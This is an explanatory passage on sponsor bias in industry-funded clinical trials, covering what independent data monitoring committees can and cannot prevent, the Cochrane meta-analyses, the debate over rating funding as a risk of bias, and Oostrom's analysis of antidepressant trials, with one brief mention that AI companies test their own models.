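# Sponsor bias in clinical trials that independent monitoring cannot block, and its counterpart in AI safety testing

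## What a monitoring committee sees and what it can change

A clinical trial tests a medical treatment on people. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive the new treatment or something else, so apart from luck, the groups should differ only in what they take. If one group does better, the treatment is the most likely reason. Regulators rely on these trials to decide whether a company may sell a drug, and doctors rely on them to decide whether to prescribe it.

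A trial's sponsor is the body that initiates it and takes responsibility for it. For a new drug, this is usually the company that hopes to sell it, so the company has a financial interest in the result of an experiment it designs and pays for. Sponsor bias is a systematic tilt of a study's results or conclusions towards the interests of its funder. Trials funded by manufacturers favour the manufacturer more often than other trials do, though researchers disagree about how much of the gap is bias. AI companies are in a similar position because they usually test the safety of their own models.

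Many large trials have a monitoring committee, also called a data monitoring committee (DMC) or a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB). This independent group of experts reviews the results so far, called interim data, while the trial is still running and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop it. The committee sees the interim data and the sponsor does not, which creates a results firewall. How much this firewall helps a reader of the finished trial depends on how many of the sponsor's decisions would be easier to bias with interim data, and several of the most important would not be.

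### One trial, from first idea to journal article

Suppose a company has developed a pill for heart attack survivors and wants to show that it prevents death and further attacks.

The company first has to choose a comparator, the treatment it will test the pill against, usually after talking to cardiologists. This could be a placebo (a dummy pill), the best established drug, or a low dose of that drug. The choice determines what a good result will mean, because a pill that beats a placebo may still be worse than what patients already take.

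The company next chooses the endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the pill works. Most trials measure several endpoints and name one as primary, and the main conclusion is based on that one. The company might count deaths alone, or deaths and heart attacks together. It could also choose a surrogate endpoint, such as blood cholesterol. A surrogate is a laboratory value or scan that stands in for an outcome patients feel. The company also decides which patients may enter, how many it needs and how long to follow them. It records all these choices in the protocol, the trial's master document.

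International standards leave these choices with the company. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry associations set common rules, makes sponsors responsible for trial design and asks only that they consider the views of others, such as patients and health professionals. Some sponsors hand the work to a steering committee. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance to sponsors, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), a steering committee may include the trial's doctors and outside experts, and usually includes sponsor representatives. It may take the main responsibility for designing the study and, in many cases, for writing the publications.

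The FDA says the lead investigators, the steering committee, the sponsor or some combination of them generally develop the analysis plan. The plan fixes, before anyone sees the results, which test statisticians will run, which subgroups they will examine and how they will handle patients who dropped out.

The company now submits the trial to the regulator, and an ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) reviews the protocol and the consent form. Either can hold up the trial. But the ethics committee mainly checks whether the risks to participants are minimized and reasonable given the likely benefits. A placebo-controlled trial can pass that test and still not show doctors whether the new pill is better than the old one.

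The sponsor then selects the investigators, the doctors who will enrol and treat patients, and they agree to follow the protocol. A computer assigns each patient to a group. In a blinded trial, patients and doctors do not know who is taking which pill, because knowing could affect what patients report and how doctors treat them. Where a heart attack is hard to classify, the sponsor may set up another committee, also blind to treatment, to decide whether each reported case meets the protocol's definition.

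Around this time the sponsor also appoints the monitoring committee, if the trial will have one. For the next few years, only the committee and the statistician who prepares its reports can compare the two groups.

After the last patient's follow-up ends, the trial is unblinded and the sponsor receives all the data. Statisticians run the final analysis. The sponsor or its steering committee drafts the article, chooses which findings to put first, and decides where and when to submit it. Even the investigators may have to wait for the results, because ICH expects them to inform their patients once the sponsor has made the results available.

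### What the committee does with interim data

Monitoring committees began in publicly funded research. Some trials had them in the early 1960s, and in 1967 an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health proposed making them formal bodies. The group reasoned that somebody had to watch the accumulating results for signs of danger, and that people closely involved in a trial might not be objective about them. Companies adopted the practice later, mostly from the 1990s.

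A monitoring committee may have as few as three members. Most are clinicians in the relevant specialty, and at least one is a biostatistician. The sponsor or the steering committee generally picks them, and the sponsor pays them. The FDA acknowledges that monitoring committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor". It recommends that members have no other continuing financial relationship with the sponsor and that none be investigators in the trial.

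Meetings typically have two parts. In the open session, which the sponsor can attend, the committee reviews recruitment, dropouts, data quality and other figures for the trial as a whole. In the closed session, without the sponsor, the members and the reporting statistician review outcomes in each treatment group. The FDA recommends that they know which group is which, since a committee that sees only "Group A" and "Group B" cannot properly weigh a drug's benefits against its harms.

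A committee may recommend stopping early for three main reasons, all of which the invented trial can illustrate. Suppose the company puts equal numbers of patients in each group and plans to continue until a total of 600 patients have died or had another heart attack. The committee will compare the groups after 200 and 400 of these events.

The first reason to stop a trial early is benefit, but checking for it repeatedly raises the risk of a false success. Statisticians often call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that if the drug did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. With one look at the data, a useless pill has a 5 percent chance of producing such a p-value. With three looks, two interim and one final, the chance of getting at least one rises to about 11 percent. Stopping at the first p-value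 below 0.05 would therefore produce too many false successes. The usual remedy is a much stricter threshold at the early looks. The company's plan might require a p-value below 0.0005 at the first look, 0.014 at the second and 0.045 at the end, which together keep the overall risk of a false success at about 5 percent.

Suppose that at the first look there are 85 events among patients on the new pill and 115 among the rest. Although the p-value is roughly 0.03, the committee should let the trial continue, because crossing the first threshold would take a split of about 75 to 125. Even if the results cross the threshold, the committee does not have to stop the trial. The members might see strong evidence of benefit together with a side effect they do not yet understand, and the FDA expects them to use their judgement.

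A committee needs less evidence to recommend stopping a trial for harm than for benefit. If the figures were reversed, with 115 events on the new pill and 85 on the comparator, it could reasonably recommend stopping, even though the same difference in the pill's favour would be too weak to justify stopping for benefit. The committee also looks for harms that no single case would reveal. The FDA gives the example of heart attacks during a trial of a diabetes drug. Diabetics have more heart attacks anyway, so nobody can attribute any particular one to the drug. Only someone who can compare the number of attacks in each group will notice that the drug may be causing them.

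The third reason is futility, which means that a trial has little chance of succeeding even if it runs to the end. If the groups had 199 and 201 events at the second look, the remaining 200 would have to split about 76 to 124 for the pill to pass the final test. Continuing would expose patients to a drug that probably does not work.

Most reviews end with a recommendation to continue as planned. The committee can also recommend stopping the trial or making a smaller change, such as a lower dose, extra screening, narrower entry criteria or a new warning in the consent form. In almost all cases, the sponsor decides whether to follow these recommendations.

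### Why the committee cannot redesign the trial

The committee can comment on the design without knowing any results only before the trial starts. The FDA sees many advantages in holding a first meeting then, so that members can discuss the protocol and the analysis plan and suggest that the sponsor or steering committee modify them. But the sponsor's side has already written both documents by that point, and it need not accept the suggestions. A prospective member who thinks the comparator is indefensible can decline to serve, which might embarrass the company but would not change the protocol.

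A monitoring committee loses most of its say over a trial's design after its first closed session, because it has then seen the accumulating results. The FDA considers people who do not know those results best placed to recommend changes to a trial's endpoints, size or entry criteria, except for changes the committee recommends on safety grounds.

A monitoring committee sees interim results so that it can protect patients, but having seen them disqualifies it from improving the trial's design. Suppose that at the second look, deaths and heart attacks are level between the groups, but far fewer patients on the new pill have been admitted to hospital with chest pain. That same month, another research group publishes a trial that counted hospital admissions in its primary endpoint, and a committee member suggests doing the same. The change may be scientifically sensible, but it would also turn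 a failing trial into a successful one, and nobody could say how much the interim results had influenced the suggestion, probably not even the member who made it.

The sponsor's side can still redesign the trial, as long as it has not seen the interim comparison of treatments. The FDA considers this an advantage of an independent committee, because a sponsor that is blind to the interim results can modify its trial in response to outside news without introducing bias. Blinding does prevent the bias that comes from knowing the results, but it doesn't stop a company from preferring a design in which its product is likely to win.

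The firewall prevents a company from using interim results to steer its trial. A company that could compare the two groups week by week could stop the trial when the results happened to look good, switch to whichever endpoint was going well, drop a subgroup that was going badly, or add patients if the trial was just missing significance. It might do some of this in good faith. The FDA warns that outsiders may be unable to judge afterwards how much such knowledge affected a decision, so the resulting bias can be neither measured nor corrected. It is therefore better to keep the results from the people who make the decisions than to try to work out their motives later.

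Interim results can still leak to the sponsor. A company statistician who prepares the closed reports may give something away by their expression in a planning meeting. Someone who knows what rate of heart attacks to expect can learn something even from pooled figures, which combine both groups. The FDA therefore prefers an outside statistician who takes no part in design decisions, although it also observed that the older practice of having the trial's main statistician report to the committee had mostly worked well.

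Even a perfect barrier would cover only the middle of the trial. The company chose its comparator before any interim data existed, when laboratory work and earlier trials had already given it a fair idea of what its pill could beat. The committee generally stops monitoring when the planned follow-up ends. Under the 2006 guidance, it has no part in the final analysis or the article, and bias has appeared in published trials even when a committee monitored them throughout.

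### Which trials have a committee, and what the 2024 draft would change

Many trials have no monitoring committee. The FDA recommends one for controlled trials that compare rates of death or serious illness, but not for most clinical studies. It considers a committee generally unnecessary for early trials, and for short trials of drugs that relieve symptoms unless the patients are at raised risk of something more serious. A trial of a hay fever tablet, for example, could end before a committee had useful data to review. US regulations require a committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. ICH says only that a sponsor "may consider" setting one up.

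In February 2024 the agency published *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a proposed replacement for its existing guidance. The draft strongly recommends a committee whenever participants are at risk of death or serious illness. It also reflects the spread of committees since 2006 to smaller trials, early trials for serious diseases, and sometimes a company's whole programme of trials for one product. *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), by the law firm King & Spalding, identifies as a major shift the draft's stronger emphasis on letting the committee see how well a treatment is working as well as how safe it is. The firm also expected that ethics committees might become more likely to refuse a trial without a monitoring committee, because under the draft they should ask about one where serious harm is possible.

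The draft is more explicit about redesign than the text it would replace. The committee's charter, its written operating rules, should state that the committee has no role in redesigning the trial after reviewing unblinded data. Adaptive trials are a partial exception, because their protocols set out in advance how the design may change as results come in, for example by dropping a dose or enrolling more patients. The monitoring committee, or a separate adaptation committee, can look at the interim comparison and recommend whether to make such a change. The FDA wants that committee to discuss hypothetical scenarios with the sponsor while the trial is still being planned, which would give it somewhat more influence over the design than a single first meeting does. Once it has seen results, though, it should apply the agreed rules and not look for new things to alter. The sponsor still makes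 the final decision on stopping a trial.

In July 2026 the FDA still marked the text as a draft, not in effect. Its list of *Newly Added Guidance Documents* includes no final version among the drug guidances issued between January and 20 October 2026. The 2006 guidance therefore still stands. Like the draft, it makes recommendations that do not bind sponsors.

### The four channels outside the firewall

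A channel, in what follows, is a decision through which a sponsor can tilt what a study reports. Four of them remain open even when a monitoring committee does its job and no interim result leaks:

1. The comparator. The sponsor can pit its product against a placebo, a weak rival or a strong rival at the wrong dose, and it settles this before the first patient enrols.
2. The endpoint, along with the choice of patients and the length of follow-up. These determine which benefits and harms the trial is able to detect.
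3. The analysis. The sponsor's side writes the plan beforehand, and after the blind is off it can depart from the plan with the full results in view.
4. Publication. The sponsor can publish some trials or outcomes and not others depending on what they found (selective publication), or describe a result in words more favourable than its numbers (spin).

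## How much more often industry-funded trials favour the sponsor

A reader can rarely tell from a single trial whether its sponsor used any of these four channels. A company that tested its drug against a weak rival may have had good clinical reasons, and readers cannot inspect a trial that never reached a journal. Across thousands of trials, though, a bias towards sponsors should be visible when manufacturers' trials are compared with those funded by governments, charities or universities.

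Researchers have compared the results of industry-funded trials with those of other trials since the mid-1990s. The usual reference today is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), written for Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews. These reviews gather the research on a question using a stated search method and rules.

### What the 2017 review counted

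Lundh and colleagues mainly asked whether industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reach results and conclusions that favour the sponsor more often than other studies do. They also asked whether industry-sponsored studies more often use methods that raise the risk of bias.

The reviewers collected papers that had already compared trials by funding source in some part of medicine, rather than examining individual trials themselves. For instance, a researcher might take every trial of a class of cholesterol drugs, sort the trials by who paid, and count how many in each group favoured the drug. A search running to 2015 added 27 such papers to the 48 in the previous version of the review, making 75. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, a later article on industry influence, the 75 papers compared more than 8,000 trials.

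An efficacy result concerns whether the product works, and usually counts as favourable when there is a statistically significant difference in favour of the sponsor's product. A harms result is the equivalent for side effects. A conclusion is the authors' written judgement, and counts as favourable when they prefer or recommend the product. Results and conclusions do not always agree. For example, a trial may find no difference in deaths while its authors still call the drug a valuable option. Researchers in this field do not all define these terms the same way, so the pooled figures combine results based on somewhat different definitions.

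### The pooled figures

Lundh and colleagues give their main findings as risk ratios, which divide the share of industry-funded studies that have a given feature by the share of other studies that have it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 50 of every 100 studies without industry funding have favourable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 industry-funded studies do.

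| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, industry against other funding | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable efficacy result | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable harms result | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusion agrees with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

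The confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For efficacy it is narrow. If 50 of 100 independent studies were favourable, between about 59 and 69 of 100 industry-funded studies would be. Lundh and colleagues graded this evidence as moderate quality, the second-highest of four grades, meaning the true figure is probably close to the estimate.

The 64 favourable industry studies are 14 more than the independent rate would produce. If the whole gap were bias, roughly one in five of those favourable results would have come out differently under an independent funder, though the figure doesn't show which ones. Some of the gap may not be bias, since companies may choose better drugs to test.

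The gap for conclusions is slightly larger, at 67 studies against 50, but the evidence is weaker. Lundh and colleagues graded it as low quality.

The harms estimate of 1.37 is close to useless, although it is larger than the efficacy estimate. If 30 of 100 independent studies had favourable harms results, the interval would be consistent with anything from 19 to 88 of 100 industry studies having them. The review's summary describes harms results as "similar" across funders, which could mislead a hurried reader, because four papers graded very low quality cannot establish either similarity or a difference.

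Conclusions matched results less often in industry-funded studies than in independent ones, with a ratio of 0.83. At that ratio, if conclusions matched results in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of 100 industry-funded studies. This suggests spin, although the upper end of the confidence interval is only just below 1.

All these ratios are based on whether each trial favoured the sponsor, so they cannot show how much industry trials exaggerate a drug's benefit. Bias that moves a result from just missing statistical significance to just reaching it counts the same as bias that doubles the apparent effect. Nineteen of the papers compared effect sizes, but they reported their data too differently to pool, and their findings varied.

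### What the standard checks do not catch

Anyone who suspects that companies run sloppy or rigged experiments would expect their trials to do badly on a risk-of-bias assessment, the standard checklist of faults in a trial's method. Lundh and colleagues compared industry and other studies on five of the usual items:

- Sequence generation: whether the order in which patients went to one group or the other was truly random.
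- Allocation concealment: whether the doctor enrolling a patient could foresee which group came next, and so steer healthier patients into one of them.
- Blinding: whether patients and doctors knew who was taking what.
- Follow-up: whether too many patients dropped out or went missing.
- Selective outcome reporting: whether the article left out outcomes that the researchers had measured.

Industry studies did better on blinding, and the reviewers found no difference on the other four items. Better blinding is not surprising, since a manufacturer can easily make a dummy pill that looks like its own product. Good blinding should reduce bias, so the remaining gap is harder to explain by poor methods.

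Most of the gap must therefore come from something these checks do not measure. Suppose the company from the previous section tests its heart pill against half the usual dose of the established drug. A computer assigns the patients, nobody knows who takes which pill, nearly everyone completes the trial, and the article reports every planned outcome. The trial passes all five checks, and the new pill does better. The result is correct, but a doctor choosing between the new pill and a full dose of the old one learns almost nothing from it.

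The finding of no difference in selective outcome reporting deserves less weight than the findings on the other items, because reviewers have trouble scoring this item. To know what a trial left out, they need its protocol, and often they have only the article. Jonathan Sterne, a statistician who works on Cochrane's methods, complained about this in a debate talk. In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (2013), he says that many reviewers mark the item "unclear" and that two reviewers of the same trial often disagree. A measure that noisy could easily miss a real difference. It also applies to one published trial at a time, so it misses trials that the sponsor never published.

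The review measured a gap but did not establish what caused it. It states that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is stronger than its data allow, because nobody assigned trials to funders at random and industry trials differ from others in size, purpose and budget. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, quotes one estimate of $21.4 million for the median cost of an industry-funded phase 3 trial, the large kind that usually precedes approval. Trials funded by Britain's public health research institute cost about £1.3 million on average.

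### Earlier reviews and newer studies

An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003), covered 30 studies and found that industry-sponsored research had about four times the odds of an outcome favouring the sponsor (odds ratio 4.05, interval 2.98 to 5.51). Odds ratios above 1 are larger than the corresponding risk ratios. If 50 of 100 independent studies are favourable, four times the odds means about 80 of 100 industry-sponsored studies are, which is still a larger gap than the later reviews found. The 2003 review also covered 13 studies that examined methods, and none of them found that industry-funded research was of poorer quality.

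*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Sismondo and colleagues, 2012), the first Cochrane review to include devices, reported risk ratios of 1.24 for favourable efficacy results and 1.31 for favourable conclusions. Both figures barely changed in the 2017 update, but the harms figure changed much more. The 2012 risk ratio for harms was 1.87 (interval 1.54 to 2.27), which looked like solid evidence that sponsored studies present products as safer. The 2017 update no longer gave solid evidence of this, so quoting the 2012 harms figure now overstates the case.

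These reviews do not independently confirm one another, because Joel Lexchin and Lisa Bero worked on all three and the 75 papers in the 2017 review include the 48 behind the 2012 figures. The gap did, however, persist when the 2017 review added 27 new papers.

The 2017 review's literature search ended more than a decade ago, and trial registration and disclosure rules have tightened since. Some recent studies of single fields report no effect of sponsorship, but a study can easily miss a gap of this size, so these results deserve a close look.

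The largest of them concerns painkillers after wisdom-tooth extraction, a common way to test new pain drugs. Rufato, Prado and colleagues (2026), in *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain*, examined 430 trials and found no significant association between sponsorship and positive results (p = 0.24), where a positive result was a statistically significant difference in pain. Among sponsored trials, 111 of 127 (87 percent) were positive, compared with 76 of 98 unsponsored trials (78 percent). These counts give a risk ratio of 1.13, with a confidence interval from about 0.99 to 1.28, which is consistent with no gap or with one as large as Cochrane's.

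The p-value of 0.24 comes from a test across four funding groups, the largest of which was 180 trials that did not report their funding. Comparing only the sponsored and unsponsored trials gives a p-value of about 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. A large gap was also impossible because 78 percent of unsponsored trials were positive, so the ratio of the two rates could not exceed 1.29 even if every sponsored trial were positive.

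None of this is evidence that the wisdom-tooth trials were biased. The sponsored trials were much larger, with a median of 199 patients against 60, and 88 percent of them included a placebo, against 58 percent of the unsponsored ones. Both features make a significant difference easier to find. A larger size makes a trial better, but whether a placebo does depends on what doctors needed to know. Rufato and colleagues also compared the outcomes researchers registered with those they published. They found differences in 10 of 24 sponsored trials and 12 of 31 unsponsored ones, which are similar proportions, but only 70 of the 430 trials had a protocol they could check.

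*Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* (Kakazu, Assis and colleagues, 2025) also found no significant effect, this time in digital therapy for insomnia, mostly apps and websites. The paper rated company involvement on a five-point scale, from none to a trial whose authors all worked for the developer, and the rating did not correlate significantly with how much the therapy improved sleep. With 28 comparisons, 12 of them involving a company, the analysis could have detected only a very strong relationship. Unlike the Cochrane review, the paper found that company involvement went with lower methodological quality, so better methods may be typical of large drug makers but not of every company that tests its own product.

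*Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* (Ornelas, Pazini and colleagues, 2024) compared fully and partly industry-funded trials of monoclonal antibodies, a class of drugs used mainly against cancer and immune diseases. All 82 trials had some industry funding, so the study has no independent group with which to test for the Cochrane gap directly. Conclusions favoured the drug in 51 of 65 fully funded trials (78 percent) and 11 of 16 partly funded ones (69 percent), a difference that chance could easily produce.

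Control over the data may matter more than how much of the trial the sponsor funds. Where the sponsor held the data and the right to publish, 47 of 58 conclusions were favourable, compared with 14 of 22 where it did not, though this difference is also not statistically significant. The difference in caution was clearer. Only 26 percent of articles from sponsor-controlled trials discussed whether further studies were needed, compared with 68 percent of the others.

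The recent studies give little reason to revise the Cochrane estimate, which averages thousands of trials, because they are too small or include too few trials that disclose their funding. They do suggest that the gap varies by field, so the average of 1.27 is a poor guide to any particular drug class.

### Whether funding should count as a risk of bias

If standard checklists miss the gap, one remedy is to add funding to them. Reviewers would then rate an industry-funded trial at higher risk of bias, much as they would a trial with poor blinding. Cochrane's methods experts debated this in 2013, with Bero in favour and Sterne against.

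Bero started from the evidence above that funding predicts favourable results and that the existing items do not account for it. Lundh and Hróbjartsson (2019), in *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, quote the mechanisms Bero had in mind: inferior comparators, biased coding of outcomes, biased analysis, selective reporting and unpublished studies. Opponents wanted reviewers to look for each of these directly. Bero replied that this assumes reviewers can identify every mechanism and measure it perfectly, when in practice they see only what the sponsor has released. Bero also rejected the argument that a funding item would be pointless in a field where companies pay for every trial. If all the trials are biased in the same direction, comparing them will not reveal the bias, so readers need the warning more.

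Sterne agreed that industry funding causes serious problems but thought the checklist was the wrong place to address them. Companies tend to employ skilled trialists who follow detailed written procedures, and Sterne saw little evidence that their methods are worse or that they commit fraud more often. The problems come mainly from the choice of comparator and from unpublished results. A sponsor's decision to hide one trial does not make a different, well-run trial biased.

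Sterne's example was the flu drug Tamiflu. The published trials may each have been sound, but a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials, was almost certainly biased because it left out negative studies. Correcting that bias requires finding the missing studies.

Another of Sterne's cases was Vioxx, a Merck painkiller intended to be gentler on the stomach than its rivals. A large trial funded by Merck compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems, but patients taking it had about five times as many heart attacks. The trial report, whose 13 principal authors all worked for Merck or had financial ties to it, suggested that naproxen protects the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger. By then, an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

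The warning was already in the published heart attack figures. A label reading "high risk of bias, industry-funded" would have given readers a reason to distrust the whole trial, including those figures, which they most needed to believe. But it might also have made some readers more sceptical of the explanation about naproxen.

Much of the disagreement is about what "bias" means. In the narrow sense, a trial is biased if its answer to its own question is wrong. In a broader sense, it is also biased if someone chose the question to get a convenient answer. Cochrane's 2011 handbook used the narrow sense. Under its guidance, reviewers should treat a particularly low dose of a comparator drug, for example, as a difference between trials and leave it out of the risk-of-bias table, because it does not directly affect whether the trial's findings are valid. The half-dose trial of the heart pill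 is unbiased by that standard but a typical case of sponsor bias by Bero's.

Bero and Sterne disagree less than they seem to. They named nearly the same mechanisms, and Sterne wanted every Cochrane review to display and discuss conflicts of interest. Where companies supply most of the evidence, Sterne advised reviewers to search especially hard for unreported results and to scrutinise the comparator. That advice is better for someone judging a particular trial, because it gives them specific things to check. Bero's argument is stronger when reviewers cannot search for unreported results, for instance because no protocol is available.

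Reviewers have handled industry funding inconsistently. Lundh and Hróbjartsson cite a check of 151 Cochrane reviews in which only 46 reported who had funded the trials. In another sample of 100 reviews, 5 added a separate item for funding or conflicts of interest, and about a quarter covered the matter under "other bias". How reviewers treat funding could change their conclusions about a whole class of drugs. One review of antidepressants found no substantial effect of industry funding. The certainty of its evidence varied, but was moderate for most comparisons involving certain drugs, including escitalopram and citalopram. Another antidepressant review rated every industry trial at high risk of bias and the quality of its evidence as very low.

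### What Cochrane's tools do now

Cochrane's current risk-of-bias tool, RoB 2, leaves out funding, as Sterne had recommended. Its five parts cover randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, the measurement of outcomes and the selection of reported results. When the 2017 review came out, Bero was still objecting to this omission, and told the University of Sydney (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

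Cochrane's researchers have since developed a separate Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT). It covers researchers as well as funders, because researchers' financial ties also predict results. In a study of 195 drug trials that Lundh and Hróbjartsson cite, the odds of a positive result were about 3.6 times as high when principal investigators had financial ties to the manufacturer, after adjustment for other differences.

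Lundh, Boutron and colleagues explain in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* how a reviewer uses the tool to assess a trial. The reviewer answers a series of questions to judge whether there is "notable concern" about the funders, then about the main academic researchers, and then about the trial as a whole. The reviewer also records whether there was enough information to judge. Notable concern is a reason to examine the trial's comparator, its outcomes and any missing evidence more closely, but it doesn't necessarily mean the trial is biased.

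The reviewer can then pool the trials with notable concern separately from those without, or leave out the trials with notable concern and see whether the result changes. Suppose a drug appears to cut heart attacks by 20 percent when ten trials are pooled, but by 5 percent when only the four without notable concern are. The case for the drug then rests largely on the other six trials. This difference does not prove bias, because the two sets may have tested different doses or enrolled different patients.

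TACIT is new, and nobody has yet shown that it makes reviews more accurate. Its developers held a final consensus meeting in May 2025. Cochrane's web page, *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, offered reviewers an unpublished version and gave early 2026 as the planned date for submitting a manuscript to a journal. Cochrane slides list problems the developers faced, including how large a conflict must be to count and what to do when information is incomplete, which is common. For example, 42 percent of the wisdom-tooth trials did not report who funded them.

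Newer trials should be easier to judge if their authors follow the reporting rules. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to a widely used standard for trial reports, asks authors to name every funder and describe its exact role in the trial's design, conduct, analysis and reporting. Its model statements include one from a Merck trial, in which the company took part in all four, including writing the report, and another in which the funders had no role in any of them.

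## Whether the difference is bias or a better choice of drugs

Late trials cost tens of millions of dollars, so companies have a strong reason to run them only for drugs they expect to succeed. Before a late trial, a company tests the drug in the laboratory and in smaller groups of patients, and drops other candidates that do badly. If most of the remaining drugs succeed in their late trials, the reason may be that the company chose well, not that the trials were biased.

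Suppose a company develops ten pills, abandons six after early tests, and puts the other four through late trials, where three succeed. A public institute runs four trials of treatments that doctors already use and disagree about, and the newer treatment does better in two. Neither funder biases its trials, but the company's success rate is 75 percent and the institute's is 50 percent. That gap is wider than the Cochrane average.

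Companies may also run their trials better. *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* describes a survey of trials in three major medical journals. The industry-funded trials were more likely to use blinding and to post their results on the US trial registry. But they also had fewer patients and more often used a placebo as the comparator.

### What equipoise predicts

Doctors generally consider it ethical to randomise patients only under equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better. If the odds are about even before each trial, new treatments should prove better roughly half the time over many trials.

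Trials without commercial sponsors come close to that. The review *Randomised trials in context* cites an analysis of 136 trials in multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. The new therapy did better in 53 percent of trials with non-profit sponsors and 74 percent of those with for-profit sponsors. The review also cites an analysis of 546 registered trials of five classes of drug, in which 50 percent of government-sponsored trials had a favourable outcome, compared with 85 percent of industry-sponsored ones.

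If companies can usually predict the result, they are giving the comparison group a treatment they expect to be worse. Fries and Krishnan used the term "design bias" for companies' use of early data to design trials they will probably win. They accepted that this happens but argued that equipoise was an outdated standard for judging it. High win rates show only that companies are good at predicting results, and a company can predict a win either because its drug is good or because it has picked a poor comparator.

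### The same two drugs under different funders

To rule out the choice of drug as the explanation, a researcher needs trials that compare the same two treatments but have different funders. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found hundreds of such trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

One example comes from 17 trials that compared Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only 1 of the 3 with other funding. Wyeth's skill at picking drugs cannot explain this difference, because every trial tested the same two drugs. Chance could explain it, because luck alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in eight. The trials also differed in other ways. For instance, some enrolled outpatients in Portugal and others enrolled inpatients in France.

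Oostrom's full analysis covers 509 published, blinded trials. About three quarters of the data come from antidepressant trials that Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues (2018) collected for *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, a review limited to adults with major depression. Oostrom counts a drug as sponsored if its manufacturer or marketer funded the trial, if an author worked for the company or declared ties to it, or if the data came from the company's website. For antidepressants, she measures success by the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, usually after about eight weeks.

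The calculation for paroxetine, an antidepressant, shows how the method works. In trials involving its maker, 47 percent of patients on paroxetine improved by that standard, compared with 31 percent on placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. Without the maker, the figures were 25 and 23 percent, a lead of 2 points. The difference between the two leads, 14 points, is the estimated effect of sponsorship. But Oostrom's *Online Appendix* shows that the lead of 2 points comes from a single trial arm (an arm is a group of patients who receive the same treatment). The figures for all five drugs that she could compare with placebo in this way are:

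| Drug tested against placebo | Lead with its maker involved, in points (arms) | Lead without, in points (arms) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paroxetine | 16.0 (29) | 2.4 (1) | 13.7 |
| Sertraline | 9.9 (11) | 4.2 (2) | 5.7 |
| Trazodone | 30.0 (6) | 21.5 (1) | 8.5 |
| Citalopram | 16.0 (4) | 9.5 (1) | 6.5 |
| Amitriptyline | 28.6 (1) | 32.5 (3) | −3.9 |

The argument depends on the pattern across many drugs, because no single row proves much. That pattern includes comparisons of one active drug with another, where the difference favoured the sponsor in 18 of 25 comparisons between antidepressants and 9 of 12 between antipsychotics.

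To combine all the trials, Oostrom uses a regression with what economists call fixed effects. In words, it assumes that:

*a drug's lead in a trial = its usual lead over that rival + a sponsorship effect, if its maker was involved + adjustments for the year and the rating scale + chance*

Each drug has a separate fixed effect for each rival, which is its usual lead over that rival. A better drug has a larger usual lead whoever pays for the trial, so its quality does not count towards the sponsorship effect. Only pairs of drugs whose funding varies from trial to trial can reveal that effect, and 348 of the 509 trials contain such a pair.

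The estimated sponsorship effect is 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.27. A standard deviation measures how widely results vary, and using it puts depression and psychosis scores on a common scale. The average advantage over a placebo or a weaker drug in these trials is 0.35 standard deviations, so the sponsorship effect is about half as large. A drug is also 28 percentage points more likely to rank first in its trial when its maker is involved.

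Better-run trials are an unlikely explanation, because they might help patients in every group, whereas Oostrom measures one group's lead over another. The effect also appears when she uses only pairs of drugs for which every trial had industry funding, and differences in skill between companies and universities cannot explain a gap between one company and another. Her estimate for these pairs is 0.25, compared with 0.16 for pairs that include trials without industry funding, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure which effect is larger. A larger effect in the industry-only pairs would make sense, because switching the funder from one company to its rival reverses the incentive, whereas a university has no drug of its own to promote.

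Luck is a more serious possibility. A drug wins approval partly because of good early results, some of which are due to chance, so later trials tend to look worse. Company trials of a given pair come about four years earlier than other trials of it, so luck could look like sponsor bias. When Oostrom adjusts for time since approval, the effect falls from 0.17 to 0.14 but remains statistically significant.

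The main estimate of one half may still be too high for the trials that matter most today. The effect falls to 0.10, about a third of the average lead, if larger trials get more weight or if trials from before 1991 are left out. For antipsychotics alone, the effect is 0.09, which could be due to chance.

### How much comes from trial design and how much from missing trials

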